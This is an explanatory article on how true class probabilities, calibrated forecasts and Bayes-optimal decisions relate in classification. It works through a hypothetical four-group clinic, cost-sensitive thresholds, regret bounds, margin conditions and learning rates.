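# Class probabilities and optimal decisions: whether a classifier can have one without the other

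## Class probabilities, decisions and calibration

Classification, in statistics and machine learning, is the task of using available information to sort cases into classes, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail, or patients into ill and well. A classifier is a program or formula that does the sorting. Many classifiers produce both a decision, such as sending an email to the junk folder, and a probability, such as a 70% chance that the email is spam. For yes/no tasks, it is possible to work out exactly how far good probabilities lead to good decisions, and how far good decisions require good probabilities somewhere inside the classifier. The answer helps determine which test of a classifier to trust for which purpose.

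### Inputs, labels and true class probabilities

In a yes/no task, every case has an input and a label. The input, x, is everything the classifier can use. The label, y, is what it must predict, and is 1 when the right answer is yes and 0 when it is no. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) has an introductory example about abalone, sea snails whose shells have varying numbers of rings. The input is the number of rings and the label is the snail's sex. Suppose we know how many snails in the whole population are male and how many are female for each number of rings. Males are the majority up to eight rings and females from nine on, so guessing "male" up to eight and "female" from nine on gives the fewest errors.

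That guess is still often wrong. The two counts are close at most ring numbers, and a more sophisticated classifier would not help, because two snails with seven rings give it the same input even when one is male and the other female. Label noise here means that the same input comes with different labels on different occasions.

The *true class probability* of an input x, written η(x) (η is the Greek letter eta), is the share of yes labels among all cases with that input. In symbols, η(x) = P(y = 1 | x), where the bar means "given". If 45 of every 100 seven-ring snails were female, the true class probability of "female" at seven rings would be 0.45. Machine-learning papers often call this quantity the posterior class probability, as *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) notes, and some authors call it the regression function.

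Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, call the true distribution of the data an ill-defined concept because nobody can observe it outside simulations. They prefer to speak of a reference distribution, meaning a model that the evaluator has chosen to trust. They are surely right about the practical problem, since each snail has a definite sex and no instrument measures the probability η(x). The objection matters less for the logic of decisions, because we can stipulate the true class probabilities in an example and work out what follows.

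A true class probability also depends on which inputs are used. Measuring shell length as well as rings would split the seven-ring snails into smaller groups, each with its own share of females, and some of the apparent noise might disappear. More generally, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) argue in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that the uncertainty left after a classifier has used all its inputs is irreducible only relative to those inputs.

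The way people produce the labels matters too. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, discuss CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, reduced to the question of whether a picture shows an animal. The original labels in effect describe the photographs before they were shrunk. For a later dataset, about 50 people labelled each shrunken picture. The share who answered "animal" evidently reflects a different and harder labelling task, so it is a poor stand-in for η(x) under the original labels. If these shares were the true class probabilities, the lowest possible error rate would be higher than the 0.05% that an existing image model already reaches on the original labels.

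### Decision rules and unavoidable errors

A *decision rule* assigns an action or a class label to each input. The actions need not match the classes; for example, a rule might also be able to abstain. For a yes/no rule, the simplest measure of success is *accuracy*, the share of cases it labels correctly.

In a hypothetical clinic, patients fall into four equally common groups, A to D. A classifier must predict whether a patient has a certain infection, and its only input is the patient's group. The true class probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, so out of 100 patients from each group, 10, 40, 60 and 90 are infected. In group B, predicting "no" is right for 60 patients and predicting "yes" is right for 40. Choosing between them at random would be right for between 40 and 60 on average. The most accurate rule therefore predicts "no" for A and B and "yes" for C and D. It is right for 90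 + 60 + 60 + 90 = 300 patients out of 400, or 75%, and no rule with the same input can avoid the other 100 errors.

In general, the better of the two answers at input x is wrong with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). The lowest error rate any rule can reach is the average of this probability over all inputs, called the Bayes error. In the clinic it is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1)/4 = 0.25. It is zero only if the input always determines the label, so that η(x) is 0 or 1 for every x.

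Accuracy counts both kinds of error alike, but a clinic would rarely want to, since sending home a patient who has the infection may do far more harm than treating one who does not. Once each kind of error is assigned a loss, every rule has an expected loss, and a rule is *Bayes-optimal* if its expected loss is the lowest that any rule with the same inputs can reach. The *regret* of a rule is its expected loss minus that of the Bayes-optimal rule, so it excludes the loss that no rule with those inputs could avoid. If every error has a loss of 1 and every right answer a loss of 0, the expected loss is the error rate. A clinic that treated everybody would be wrong about 200 of its 400 patients, an expected loss of 0.5. The Bayes-optimal rule has an expected loss of 0.25, so the clinic's regret would be 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

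Many decision rules output "yes" whenever the probability of the event is above a fixed *threshold*. The threshold is 0.5 if the two kinds of error are equally bad, and higher or lower if one is worse.

### Forecasts and calibration

A model's *forecast* f(x) is the probability it assigns to a class. It may differ from the true class probability η(x), and the difference is hard to see because we can compare forecasts only with labels. The standard comparison checks whether the model is *calibrated*, meaning that P(y = 1 | f(x) = p) = p for every forecast p it makes. For example, it rains on 60% of the days when a calibrated weather model forecasts a 60% chance of rain.

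The idea comes from weather forecasting. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that compares 123 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained on 8 of the 15 days (53%) when the forecast was between 40% and 49%. Forecasts in that range were therefore somewhat low, which no single day could have shown, though 15 days is still a small sample.

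Calibration is a weaker property than equality with the true class probability. The true class probability is conditional on the input x, whereas calibration is conditional only on the forecast f(x). A calibrated forecast therefore has to match only the average of the true class probabilities over all the inputs that share it, and those probabilities may differ widely. Gopalan and Hu (2025) remark in a footnote to *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that one calibrated model may give tomorrow a 60% chance of rain while another gives it 30%. Both models can be calibrated because each number is an average over a different set of days.

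At the extreme, a model can ignore its input, predict the event's overall frequency for every case, and still be calibrated. Ushio and colleagues consider two equally common classes that never overlap, so the best possible classifier makes no errors. Predicting 0.5 for every case is perfectly calibrated here, but treating that 0.5 as η(x) would give a lowest possible error rate of 50% instead of the true value of zero.

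Milder cases are harder to notice. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that attaches a confidence of 0.8 to every answer and gets 80% of them right, while the remaining 20% all confuse minutes with hours. The model is calibrated because 0.8 matches its overall accuracy. Yet if the input reveals which answers involve converting between minutes and hours, the true probability of a correct answer is 0 for those and 1 for the others, so 0.8 is wrong for every answer.

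Medical statisticians, who build formulas for patients' risks, have separate names for these properties. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues distinguish four levels. Mean calibration requires only that the average forecast match the overall frequency of the event. Weak calibration also requires that the forecasts not be too extreme or too close to the average on the whole, which statisticians check by fitting a slope whose target value is 1. Moderate calibration is the ordinary calibration defined above. Strong calibration requires the forecast to match the observed frequency for every combination of inputs, which amounts to f(x) = η(x) everywhere.

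They regard strong calibration as unrealistic, and their simulations show how hard it is to check. Four inputs with three values each make 81 combinations. With 100 test patients, many combinations contain a single patient, so the observed frequency in each of those can only be 0 or 1. When they used 10,000 patients to build the model and another 10,000 to test it, the observed frequencies still did not match the forecasts, although the model had the correct form. The results were close to perfect only with 10 million patients for each step.

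### Five forecasters

The true class probabilities in the clinic example are stipulated, so comparing a model's forecasts with them takes only simple arithmetic, whereas the same comparison is impractical with real patients. The table compares five models with these probabilities, and its last column gives the average distance between each model's forecast and the true class probability.

| Model | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D | Calibrated? | Average distance |
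|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *True class probability* | *0.1* | *0.4* | *0.6* | *0.9* | | |
| Exact | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | yes | 0 |
| Exaggerating | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 | no | 0.235 |
| Merging | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.9 | yes | 0.125 |
| Near-miss | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.9 | no | 0.055 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | 0.25 |

The merging model is calibrated, although this is less obvious than for the other models. It forecasts 35% for both group A and group C, and 70 of the 200 patients in those groups have the infection, 10 from A and 60 from C. The forecast is therefore correct for the two groups combined, but far too high for A and far too low for C. The constant model is calibrated in the same way, since it forecasts 50% for all four groups and 200 of the 400 patients have the infection. The exaggerating model is badly miscalibrated. It forecasts 2% for group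 B, where 40% of the patients have the infection. The near-miss model is less miscalibrated, forecasting 51% for group B, where the true figure is 40%, and 49% for group C, where it is 60%.

Three calibrated models give a patient from group C probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.5. Calibrated forecasts are also not always closer to the true class probabilities than uncalibrated ones. The near-miss model is not calibrated, but its forecasts are closer to the true probabilities than those of the merging or constant model. Even the exaggerating model is slightly closer on average than the constant one.

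The looser checks separate the models less well. All five models have an average forecast of exactly 0.5, the overall infection rate, so they all have mean calibration. The calibration slope, which should be 1, is about 0.27 for the exaggerating model, so that model is clearly miscalibrated. The slope is about 0.99 for the near-miss model, so few people would question that model's calibration.

### Three claims

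The supposition that good probabilities and good decisions come together breaks up into three separate claims:

Claim 1: Anyone who knows the true class probability of every input can make Bayes-optimal decisions, whatever the errors cost.

Claim 2: A model whose decisions are Bayes-optimal has forecasts equal to the true class probabilities.

Claim 3: Anyone who acts on calibrated forecasts as though they were the true class probabilities makes Bayes-optimal decisions.

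Claim 1 is a basic tenet of decision theory. The procedure behind it, as Ferrer and Ramos describe it, is to weight the costs of each available action by the class probabilities for each input and choose the action with the lowest total. The patient count above supports the claim only for the clinic where both kinds of error have the same cost.

Claim 2 goes in the opposite direction, from a classifier's decisions to its probabilities. It sounds too strong as stated, and a cautious person might prefer "close to" instead of "equal to". But people rely on some version of it whenever they conclude that a classifier's percentages deserve belief because it is rarely wrong. This inference is common because the error rate is, as Ushio and colleagues observe, arguably the most common measure of a classifier.

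Claim 3 matters most in practice, because an evaluator can check whether a classifier is calibrated but usually can't check whether its scores equal η(x). Silva Filho and colleagues write that one can simply apply a threshold to the scores of a sufficiently calibrated classifier to minimise the expected cost of its errors. A medical example seems to support them. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, which an earlier study had tested on 2 million British patients. The two were about equally good at ranking patients by risk, but one was well calibrated and the other overestimated risk. If doctors intervened at a risk of 20%, the calibrated formula would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the other would select 206.

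Ferrer and Ramos take the opposite view, that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's probabilities to be useful. The heart-disease case does not refute them, because it compares a calibrated formula with a miscalibrated one. Claim 3 uses a harder standard, the best rule anyone could build from the same inputs.

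## From class probabilities to the best decision, and what errors cost

Anyone who knows the true class probabilities can make Bayes-optimal decisions, whatever the errors cost (Claim 1). The proof is short because a decision rule can treat each input separately.

### The best answer for each input

Suppose that right answers cost nothing, a false alarm (answering yes when the label is no) costs c_FA, and a missed case (answering no when the label is yes) costs c_M. At an input x, yes is a false alarm with probability 1 − η(x), so its expected cost is (1 − η(x)) · c_FA. No misses a case with probability η(x), so its expected cost is η(x) · c_M. Yes is the cheaper answer when

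η(x) · c_M > (1 − η(x)) · c_FA,

which rearranges to

η(x) > c_FA / (c_FA + c_M).

The fraction on the right is the threshold, t. When η(x) equals t, the two answers cost the same and either will do.

The expected cost of a rule is the average, over all inputs, of its expected cost at each one. A rule that always picks the answer with the lower expected cost has the lowest possible average, because no other rule can do better at any input. Choosing at random does not help, because the expected cost of a random choice lies between those of the two answers. This result holds for any number of inputs, however η(x) varies among them.

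In the clinic, equal costs give a threshold of 0.5, so groups C and D get a yes. If a missed infection costs 4 and a needless treatment costs 1, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and group B gets a yes too. Treating a patient from B costs 0.6 on average, while sending one home costs 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The best rule now costs (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1)/4 = 0.375 per patient on average. The old rule would cost 0.625, a regret of 0.25. Silva Filho and colleagues consider the opposite case, where false alarms are four times as costly as misses. The threshold is then 0.8, and only group D gets a yes.

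Right answers may also have costs, since treatment is expensive even for patients who need it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, therefore gives each of the four combinations of answer and label its own cost. The threshold formula still holds if c_FA is the extra cost of yes over no when the label is no, and c_M is the extra cost of no over yes when the label is yes. Elkan requires both extra costs to be positive, meaning that for either label the wrong answer must cost more than the right one. If only one is positive, the same answer is best for every input, whatever the probabilities.

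The costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to refuse a credit-card payment of x dollars. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in goodwill. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full x dollars, and approving a legitimate one earns 0.02x. Refusing has the higher expected value when the probability of fraud is above (20 + 0.02x)/(40 + 1.02x). This threshold is about 0.40 for a payment of $10, 0.15 for $100 and 0.04 for $1,000, so the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment even if it is 95% likely to be legitimate.

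Elkan also warns against cost tables that mix baselines. One table, published with a set of German loan data, puts the cost of lending to a customer who defaults at 5, the cost of turning away a good customer at 1, and everything else at 0. Elkan objects that refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the customer is, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. This is right about the bank's accounts, because the table adds forgone profits to real losses, but correcting it doesn't change the decisions. Whether turning away a good customer counts as a loss of 1 or lending to one counts as a gain of 1, the bank should refuse when the probability of default is above 1/6. The decision depends only on the difference between lending and refusing for each type of customer, which is the same in both tables.

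### Several classes, and the option to abstain

With more than two classes, a single threshold is no longer enough, but the best answer is still the one with the lowest probability-weighted cost. Györfi (2018) proves in *Nonparametric Decisions* that no rule has a lower average cost, for any finite number of classes and any table of non-negative costs. The proof again compares the costs at each input and then averages over inputs.

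The best answer is the most probable class when all errors cost the same, but it can be the least probable class when costs differ. Suppose a patient is healthy with probability 0.5, has a viral infection with probability 0.4 and a bacterial one with probability 0.1. Every error costs 1, except that missing a bacterial infection costs 20. The answer "healthy" then has an expected cost of 0.4 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.4, "viral" has 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.5, and "bacterial" has the lowest, 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

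Abstaining is one more possible answer with a cost of its own. If the clinic can refer a patient to a specialist at a cost r, the referral is cheaper than no when r < η(x) · c_M, and cheaper than yes when r < (1 − η(x)) · c_FA. The best rule therefore abstains when

r/c_M < η(x) < 1 − r/c_FA.

With both errors costing 1 and a referral costing 0.3, this is the range from 0.3 to 0.7, so the clinic should refer groups B and C. Its average cost falls from 0.25 to (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1)/4 = 0.2. If a referral cost 0.5 or more, the range would be empty and abstaining would never reduce the average cost. The same comparison is relevant to when a language model should decline to answer a question.

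Sometimes the clinic has a fixed number of referrals instead of a price for each one. With equal error costs, it should refer the patients whose probabilities are closest to 0.5, since it is most likely to get those wrong. Either way, it needs to know more about a patient than which side of 0.5 the probability is on.

### When costs or base rates change

A clinic whose costs never change could discard the probabilities and keep only the rule "no for A and B, yes for C and D". But if a missed infection becomes four times as costly as a false alarm, group B should move to yes while group A stays at no. The rule gives A and B the same answer, so it doesn't show that B is much closer to the threshold.

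The clinic could look for a new rule by experiment. Many classifiers produce scores that rank cases well even though they are poor probabilities. Elkan's example is naive Bayes, which treats the features of a case as independent within each class and tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. With such a classifier, the clinic can use labelled data to find the best score to use as a threshold. *Cost-sensitive Multi-class Classification* describes the usual tool for this, the ROC curve, which plots the share of true cases caught against the share of other cases wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The user picks the point on the curve with the lowest total cost. Silva Filho and colleagues note that this search has to be repeated whenever the costs or the class frequencies change, whereas someone with good probabilities only has to recompute the threshold, which is a simple fraction.

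Another approach is to retrain the classifier on altered data. Most learning methods aim for accuracy and so have an implicit threshold of 0.5. Elkan proves that such a method will make decisions at a threshold t if the number of "no" examples in the training data is multiplied by t/(1 − t). For t = 0.2, that means keeping a quarter of them. But changing the class balance has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce, so Elkan recommends training on the original data and computing the decisions from the estimated probabilities.

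Probabilities do need one correction when the overall frequency of the event, its *base rate*, changes. Suppose an infection becomes more common, so that the base rate rises from b to b′. The formula is simplest in odds, where a probability p has odds p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the odds of infection for a patient with input x are the odds in the whole population multiplied by a ratio, namely how common x is among infected people relative to uninfected people. If the epidemic changes nothing except the number of infected people, the ratio stays as it was. The new odds are therefore

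η′(x)/(1 − η′(x)) = η(x)/(1 − η(x)) × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)].

In the clinic the base rate is 0.5, which is odds of 1. If it rises to 0.8, which is odds of 4, every patient's odds are multiplied by 4. Group B's odds rise from 2/3 to 8/3, so its probability rises from 0.4 to about 0.73. At equal costs, the best decision for group B changes from no to yes. The other three groups move from 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 to about 0.31, 0.86 and 0.97, and their best decisions stay the same.

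A clinic that kept its old rule might not notice the change. The rule misses 25% of infected patients and raises a false alarm for 25% of uninfected ones, so it is wrong for 25% of all patients at any base rate. The best rule after the change is wrong for only 15%, so the clinic's regret would rise from 0 to 0.10 while its accuracy stayed the same.

Silva Filho and colleagues describe an equivalent shortcut, which is to keep the old probabilities and move the threshold. If a classifier was trained on equal numbers of each class and is then used where positives outnumber negatives four to one, the threshold at equal costs drops from 0.5 to 0.2. Changes in costs and base rates can also offset each other. If the base rate rises to 0.8 and false alarms become four times as costly as misses, the threshold for the corrected probabilities is 0.8, and the best rule is again to predict yes for C and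 D only.

The correction depends on each class keeping the same mix of inputs. A new strain of the infection that mainly affected group A would change that mix, and no formula based on the base rate alone could then recover the new probabilities. Elkan's theorem is also stated for true probabilities, so any errors in a model's forecasts will carry over when it is applied to them.

### What wrong probabilities cost

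Real models have forecasts, not true class probabilities, so a guarantee for exact probabilities is useful only if nearly exact ones give nearly optimal decisions. They do, and the reason is a simple identity. Take equal costs, and consider an input where a rule's decision differs from the best one. The best decision is wrong with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), and the other decision is wrong with probability max(η(x), 1 − η(x)). The difference is |2η(x) − 1|. Where the two decisions agree, the rule loses nothing. Averaging over all inputs gives

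regret = average of |2η(x) − 1| over all inputs, counting 0 wherever the rule agrees with the best rule.

A wrong decision therefore causes a large loss at an input whose true class probability is near 0 or 1, and almost none where it is near 0.5. With unequal costs, the same subtraction gives a loss of (c_FA + c_M) · |η(x) − t| for each input where the decisions differ. This matches the regret of 0.25 found above for the clinic that kept its old rule after missed infections became four times as costly. The old rule was wrong only for group B, where the loss is 5 × |0.4 − 0.2| = 1, and B is a quarter of the patients.

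Now suppose the rule comes from a forecast f(x), with yes whenever f(x) > 0.5. Its decision can differ from the best one only if f(x) and η(x) are on opposite sides of 0.5 (or one of them is exactly there). In that case the distance from η(x) to f(x) is at least the distance from η(x) to 0.5. So |2η(x) − 1|, which is twice the distance from η(x) to 0.5, is at most 2|f(x) − η(x)|. Averaging again,

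regret ≤ 2 × average of |f(x) − η(x)|.

With other costs, the factor 2 becomes c_FA + c_M. Györfi proves that with several classes, the regret is at most twice the largest entry in the cost table, multiplied by the sum of the average errors of all the class probabilities.

This bound makes Claim 1 robust to small forecast errors. For any distribution of inputs and labels, a model whose forecasts are off by 0.01 on average has an error rate at most 0.02 above the best possible one. A large average forecast error allows a large regret but does not imply one, and two of the five forecasters show how far below the bound regret can be.

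The exaggerating forecaster has an average error of 0.235, so the bound allows a regret of up to 0.47. Its actual regret is 0. Its forecasts for groups B and C are far off but on the correct side of 0.5, so all four of its decisions are optimal.

The near-miss forecaster has an average error of only 0.055, so the bound on its regret is 0.11. Its actual regret is 0.10, because its forecasts for B and C, 0.51 and 0.49, are both just on the wrong side of 0.5. Each mistake gives its group a regret of |2η − 1| = 0.2, and the average over the four groups is (0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.10. Moving the two forecasts closer to 0.5, while keeping them on the wrong side, would bring the bound as close to the regret as one likes, so no factor smaller than 2 holds in general.

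Which of the two models does better depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed infection is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.2. The near-miss forecaster then leads to the best decision for every group, while the exaggerating one leads to group B being sent home, for a regret of 0.25.

### Few inputs near the threshold

The factor-of-two bound counts every forecasting error as if it could change a decision. Most can't, because a small error matters only when the true class probability is close to the threshold. How much regret a given amount of error causes therefore depends on how many inputs are that close. The *margin condition* puts this into a formula. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers*, write it for a threshold of 1/2 as

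P(0 < |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ u) ≤ C₀ · u^α for every u > 0.

The left-hand side is the share of inputs whose true class probability is within u of 1/2, excluding inputs exactly at 1/2, where either answer is optimal. C₀ is a constant, and the margin exponent α describes how quickly the share shrinks as u gets smaller. With α = 0 the condition imposes no restriction. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x, the share within u of 1/2 is 2u, so α = 1. The most favourable case, written α = ∞, is a gap around 1/2 that contains no inputs. The clinic has such a gap, since no group is closer than 0.1 to 1/2.

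The condition improves the bound. If a model's forecasts are all within ε of the true probabilities, its decisions can be wrong only where η(x) is within ε of 1/2. By the condition, those inputs make up a share of at most C₀ · ε^α, and a wrong decision on any of them adds at most 2ε to the regret at that input. The overall regret is therefore at most 2C₀ · ε^(1+α). In the example with η(x) = x and forecasts within 0.01 of the truth, this bound is 0.0004, compared with 0.02 from the factor-of-two bound. In the clinic, any model whose forecasts are all off by less than 0.1 has no regret. This result doesn't cover the near-miss forecaster, which is off by 0.11 in two groups.

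A regret on the order of the squared error, as in this example (an error of 0.01 gives a regret on the order of 0.0001), is typical of α = 1. *Fast rates for the classification of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2026) studies a harder problem, telling apart two kinds of random path that fluctuate around an average level. The paper proves that the margin condition, which it calls the "organizing principle of classification theory", holds there with α = 1 as long as the two kinds are sufficiently separated, and obtains the squared rate.

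A margin can be good overall but bad in a small group, such as patients over 80, if many of that group's cases are borderline. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) therefore states the margin condition separately for each group, with its own exponent and constant.

### How fast a learned classifier approaches the best rule

The margin also affects how much data a classifier needs. Without any assumption about η, there is no guarantee that a classifier's regret will shrink quickly as the number of labelled examples, n, grows. Suppose there are a million equally common inputs, each with a fixed label unrelated to the labels of the others. The best rule makes no errors, but after 1,000 examples a classifier has seen at most 0.1% of the inputs and can only guess about the rest, so its error rate is still about 50%.

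Learning works because similar inputs tend to have similar probabilities. Audibert and Tsybakov express this with a smoothness exponent β. For β up to 1, η(x) and η(z) differ by at most a constant times ‖x − z‖^β. For larger β, η also has derivatives, and the same bound applies to the error of approximating η(z) by the Taylor polynomial of η at x. They analyse *plug-in classifiers*, which estimate η from the data and then compare the estimate with 1/2.

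To estimate η at a point, the method uses the labelled examples within some distance h of it. With d input variables, about n · h^d examples fall in that neighbourhood, and the random error of an average over them is of order 1/√(n · h^d). A wider neighbourhood reduces this error but adds another, because η itself changes by about h^β across it. The two balance when h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), and the estimate is then off by about n^(−β/(2β+d)). Raising this to the power 1 + α, as in the last bound, gives the rate in Audibert and Tsybakov's theorem:

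regret ≤ C · n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

Here n is the number of labelled examples, β the smoothness of η, d the number of input variables, α the margin exponent and C a constant that does not depend on n. The theorem also assumes that the inputs fill a reasonably shaped region, where their density stays above some positive constant.

No estimate from random data is certain to be within a fixed distance of the truth everywhere, as this sketch assumes. The full proof therefore splits the inputs at a distance δ from the threshold. Inputs closer than δ contribute at most 2C₀ · δ^(1+α) to the regret. An input farther away contributes only if the estimate there is off by more than δ, and the probability of an error that large falls exponentially as δ grows. Setting δ to about the typical size of the estimation error makes both parts equally small.

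With two input variables and β = 2, the estimation error is of order n^(−1/3), which is 0.1 for 1,000 examples and 0.01 for a million, ignoring constants. With α = 0, the regret bound shrinks no faster than that. With α = 1, it is of order n^(−2/3), or 0.01 for 1,000 examples and 0.0001 for a million. The rate has a matching lower bound when αβ ≤ d, so no classifier of any type can have a faster rate across all the problems that satisfy the assumptions.

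Without the density assumption, some inputs can be very rare. The classifier then has few examples near them, and the best rate slows to n^(−β(1+α)/((2+α)β+d)). In the example with α = 1, that is n^(−1/2), or about 0.03 for 1,000 examples.

### Rates faster than 1/n

Audibert and Tsybakov used plug-in classifiers to disprove two conjectures. The first was that regret could not shrink faster than 1/n. The second was that regret generally shrinks more slowly for plug-in classifiers than for methods that skip the probabilities and choose, from a fixed family of rules, the one with the fewest errors on the training data.

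The probability of a wrong decision can fall exponentially with the sample size n, which is much faster than 1/n. Suppose the infection rate in group B is 0.4, and the clinic, not knowing this, estimates it from a sample of 500 patients from that group. The typical error of the estimate is √(0.4 × 0.6/500), or about 0.02, and shrinking it tenfold would take a hundred times as many patients. But the decision goes wrong only if at least half of the sample is infected. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, the probability of that is at most e^(−2 × 500 × 0.1²) = e^(−10), less than 1 in 20,000. With 1,000 patients it is less than 1 in 400 million.

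Audibert and Tsybakov prove more generally that if there is a gap around 1/2 and η has any degree of smoothness, the regret of a suitable plug-in classifier falls exponentially with n. Without a gap, the rate can still beat 1/n when the exponent β(1+α)/(2β+d) is greater than 1, which requires (α − 1)β > d. The paper states the weaker condition αβ > d, but this is not sufficient, because it holds for d = 1, α = 1/2 and β = 3, where the exponent is only 4.5/7, or about 0.64.

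Such problems are rare, because α and β work against each other. A smooth η can only cross 1/2 gradually, and the inputs where it is close to 1/2 keep α small. Audibert and Tsybakov show that if α and αβ are both greater than 1, η cannot cross 1/2 anywhere inside the region where the inputs lie. In their example of a problem with a rate faster than 1/n, the inputs are spread evenly over a ball in at least three dimensions, and η is 1/2 at the centre and falls off with the square of the distance from it. Since η never exceeds 1/2, the best answer is no everywhere. If the best answer changes from one region to another, such a rate requires something like a gap without inputs between the regions.

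It was unclear for longer whether neural networks could also reach such rates. Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers*, prove that they can, for networks that minimise the squared error on the training data plus a penalty on the size of the weights. If there is a gap around the threshold and η is sufficiently smooth, the regret falls faster than any chosen power of 1/n. With a margin but no gap, the rate gets close to 1/n. The guarantee is for the network that exactly minimises this objective, which ordinary training may not find.

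All of these rates depend on α and β, which nobody can determine from a finite set of labels. The rates explain why some classification problems need little data, but practitioners can rarely use them to predict a particular model's regret.

### In what sense deciding is easier than estimating

Györfi concludes that classification is generally easier than estimating the class probabilities, because the error rate depends on how η behaves near the decision boundary. This is a theorem, with no margin condition, when estimation error is measured by the root mean squared error of the forecasts, which is the square root of the average of (f(x) − η(x))². If this error goes to zero as the amount of data grows, the regret goes to zero faster, in the sense that the ratio of regret to root mean squared error also goes to zero.

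By the argument behind the factor-of-two bound, regret is at most twice the average of |f(x) − η(x)|, with the error counted as zero wherever the decision is right. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that average to the root mean squared error multiplied by the square root of the share of inputs with wrong decisions, again leaving out inputs exactly at 1/2. The proof again splits the inputs into two groups. In the first, the true class probability is within a small distance u of 1/2, and choosing a small u makes this group's share as small as one likes. In the second, a wrong decision requires a forecast that is off by at least u, and such forecasts become rare as the estimates improve. The factor multiplying the root mean squared error therefore shrinks to zero.

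How quickly it shrinks depends on the problem, and the rate can be arbitrarily slow. Under a margin condition with exponent α, Györfi gives a short proof that regret is at most a constant times the mean squared error raised to the power (1+α)/(2+α). With α = 0 this power gives the root mean squared error, and as α grows it approaches the mean squared error, which is much smaller when the errors are small. When the input determines the label, the error rate is at most four times the mean squared error without any further condition, because every true class probability is 0 or 1 and a wrong decision requires a forecast that is off by at least 1/2.

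The theorem fails if one measures the error by the average of |f(x) − η(x)| instead. Suppose a model is exact for all patients except a share s, who have a true probability of 0.4 and get a forecast of 0.51. Its average error is 0.11s and its regret is 0.2s, so the regret is about 1.8 times the average error however small s becomes. The root mean squared error is 0.11√s, which for small s is far larger than the regret. Deciding is easier than estimating when the errors are spread over many inputs, most of which are not close calls, but not when the errors are concentrated on the close calls.

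A classifier's decisions can become perfect while its probability estimates stay wrong. Kernel methods estimate η at a point as a weighted average of all the observed labels, with weights that fall off with distance, for example along a bell curve of fixed width. Suppose half the cases are at one location and are all yes, and the other half are one standard deviation of that curve away and are all no. As the data accumulate, the estimate settles at 1/(1 + e^(−1/2)), or about 0.62, at the first location and at about 0.38 at the second. With enough data the classifier makes no errors, but its estimated probability for an event that is certain stays near 62%.

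## Why the best decisions do not reveal the probabilities

A model can make Bayes-optimal decisions even if its forecasts don't equal the true class probabilities, so Claim 2 is false. The exaggerating forecaster is a counterexample. When the two kinds of error are weighted equally, its decisions are right for 75% of patients, the most that any rule with this input can achieve, but all four of its forecasts (0.01, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99) differ from the true probabilities.

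### What a decision does reveal

With equal misclassification costs, the best decision for an input x depends only on whether the true class probability η(x) is above or below 0.5. Any of the infinitely many forecasts on the same side of 0.5 therefore gives the best decision. For example, replacing every η(x) by η²/(η² + (1 − η)²) turns 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 into about 0.01, 0.31, 0.69 and 0.99 without changing any decision. The forecasts need not even keep the groups in order. Swapping the forecasts for groups A and B, so that A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.1, would leave all four decisions the same. Models trained with some losses learn only which side of the threshold the probability is on.

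An observer who knows that a rule is Bayes-optimal can infer only an interval for the probability η(x) of each input. A yes means that η(x) is at least the threshold t, and a no means that it is at most t. With t = 0.5, a forecast on the correct side of the threshold can still be off by almost 0.5. With t = 0.2, a yes is compatible with any probability from 0.2 to 1, so the forecast can be off by as much as 0.8.

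The rule's accuracy adds only the average distance of the true probabilities from 0.5. At equal costs, an optimal rule is right at input x with probability 1/2 + |η(x) − 1/2|, so an accuracy of 75% means that this average distance is 0.25. In the clinic, the distances for the four groups are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, but the accuracy would be the same if the probabilities were 0.25 in groups A and B and 0.75 in C and D.

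The intervals include the threshold t itself because two Bayes-optimal rules can disagree about a tie. If two rules are both known to be optimal and give different answers for a group, its true class probability must be t. This is the only case where decisions at a single threshold reveal a probability exactly.

With more than two classes, the decision reveals even less. At equal costs it identifies the most probable class, but with three classes the probabilities could be 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 or 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. With 1,000 classes, the most probable class could have a probability barely above 0.001. The decision doesn't show how the other classes rank, only that none of them has a probability above 0.5. Extra actions narrow the range of possible probabilities. If the clinic can refer patients at a cost of 0.3, a choice of no, referral or yes means that η(x) is between 0 and 0.3, between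 0.3 and 0.7, or between 0.7 and 1, respectively. Decisions at enough different thresholds would determine η(x).

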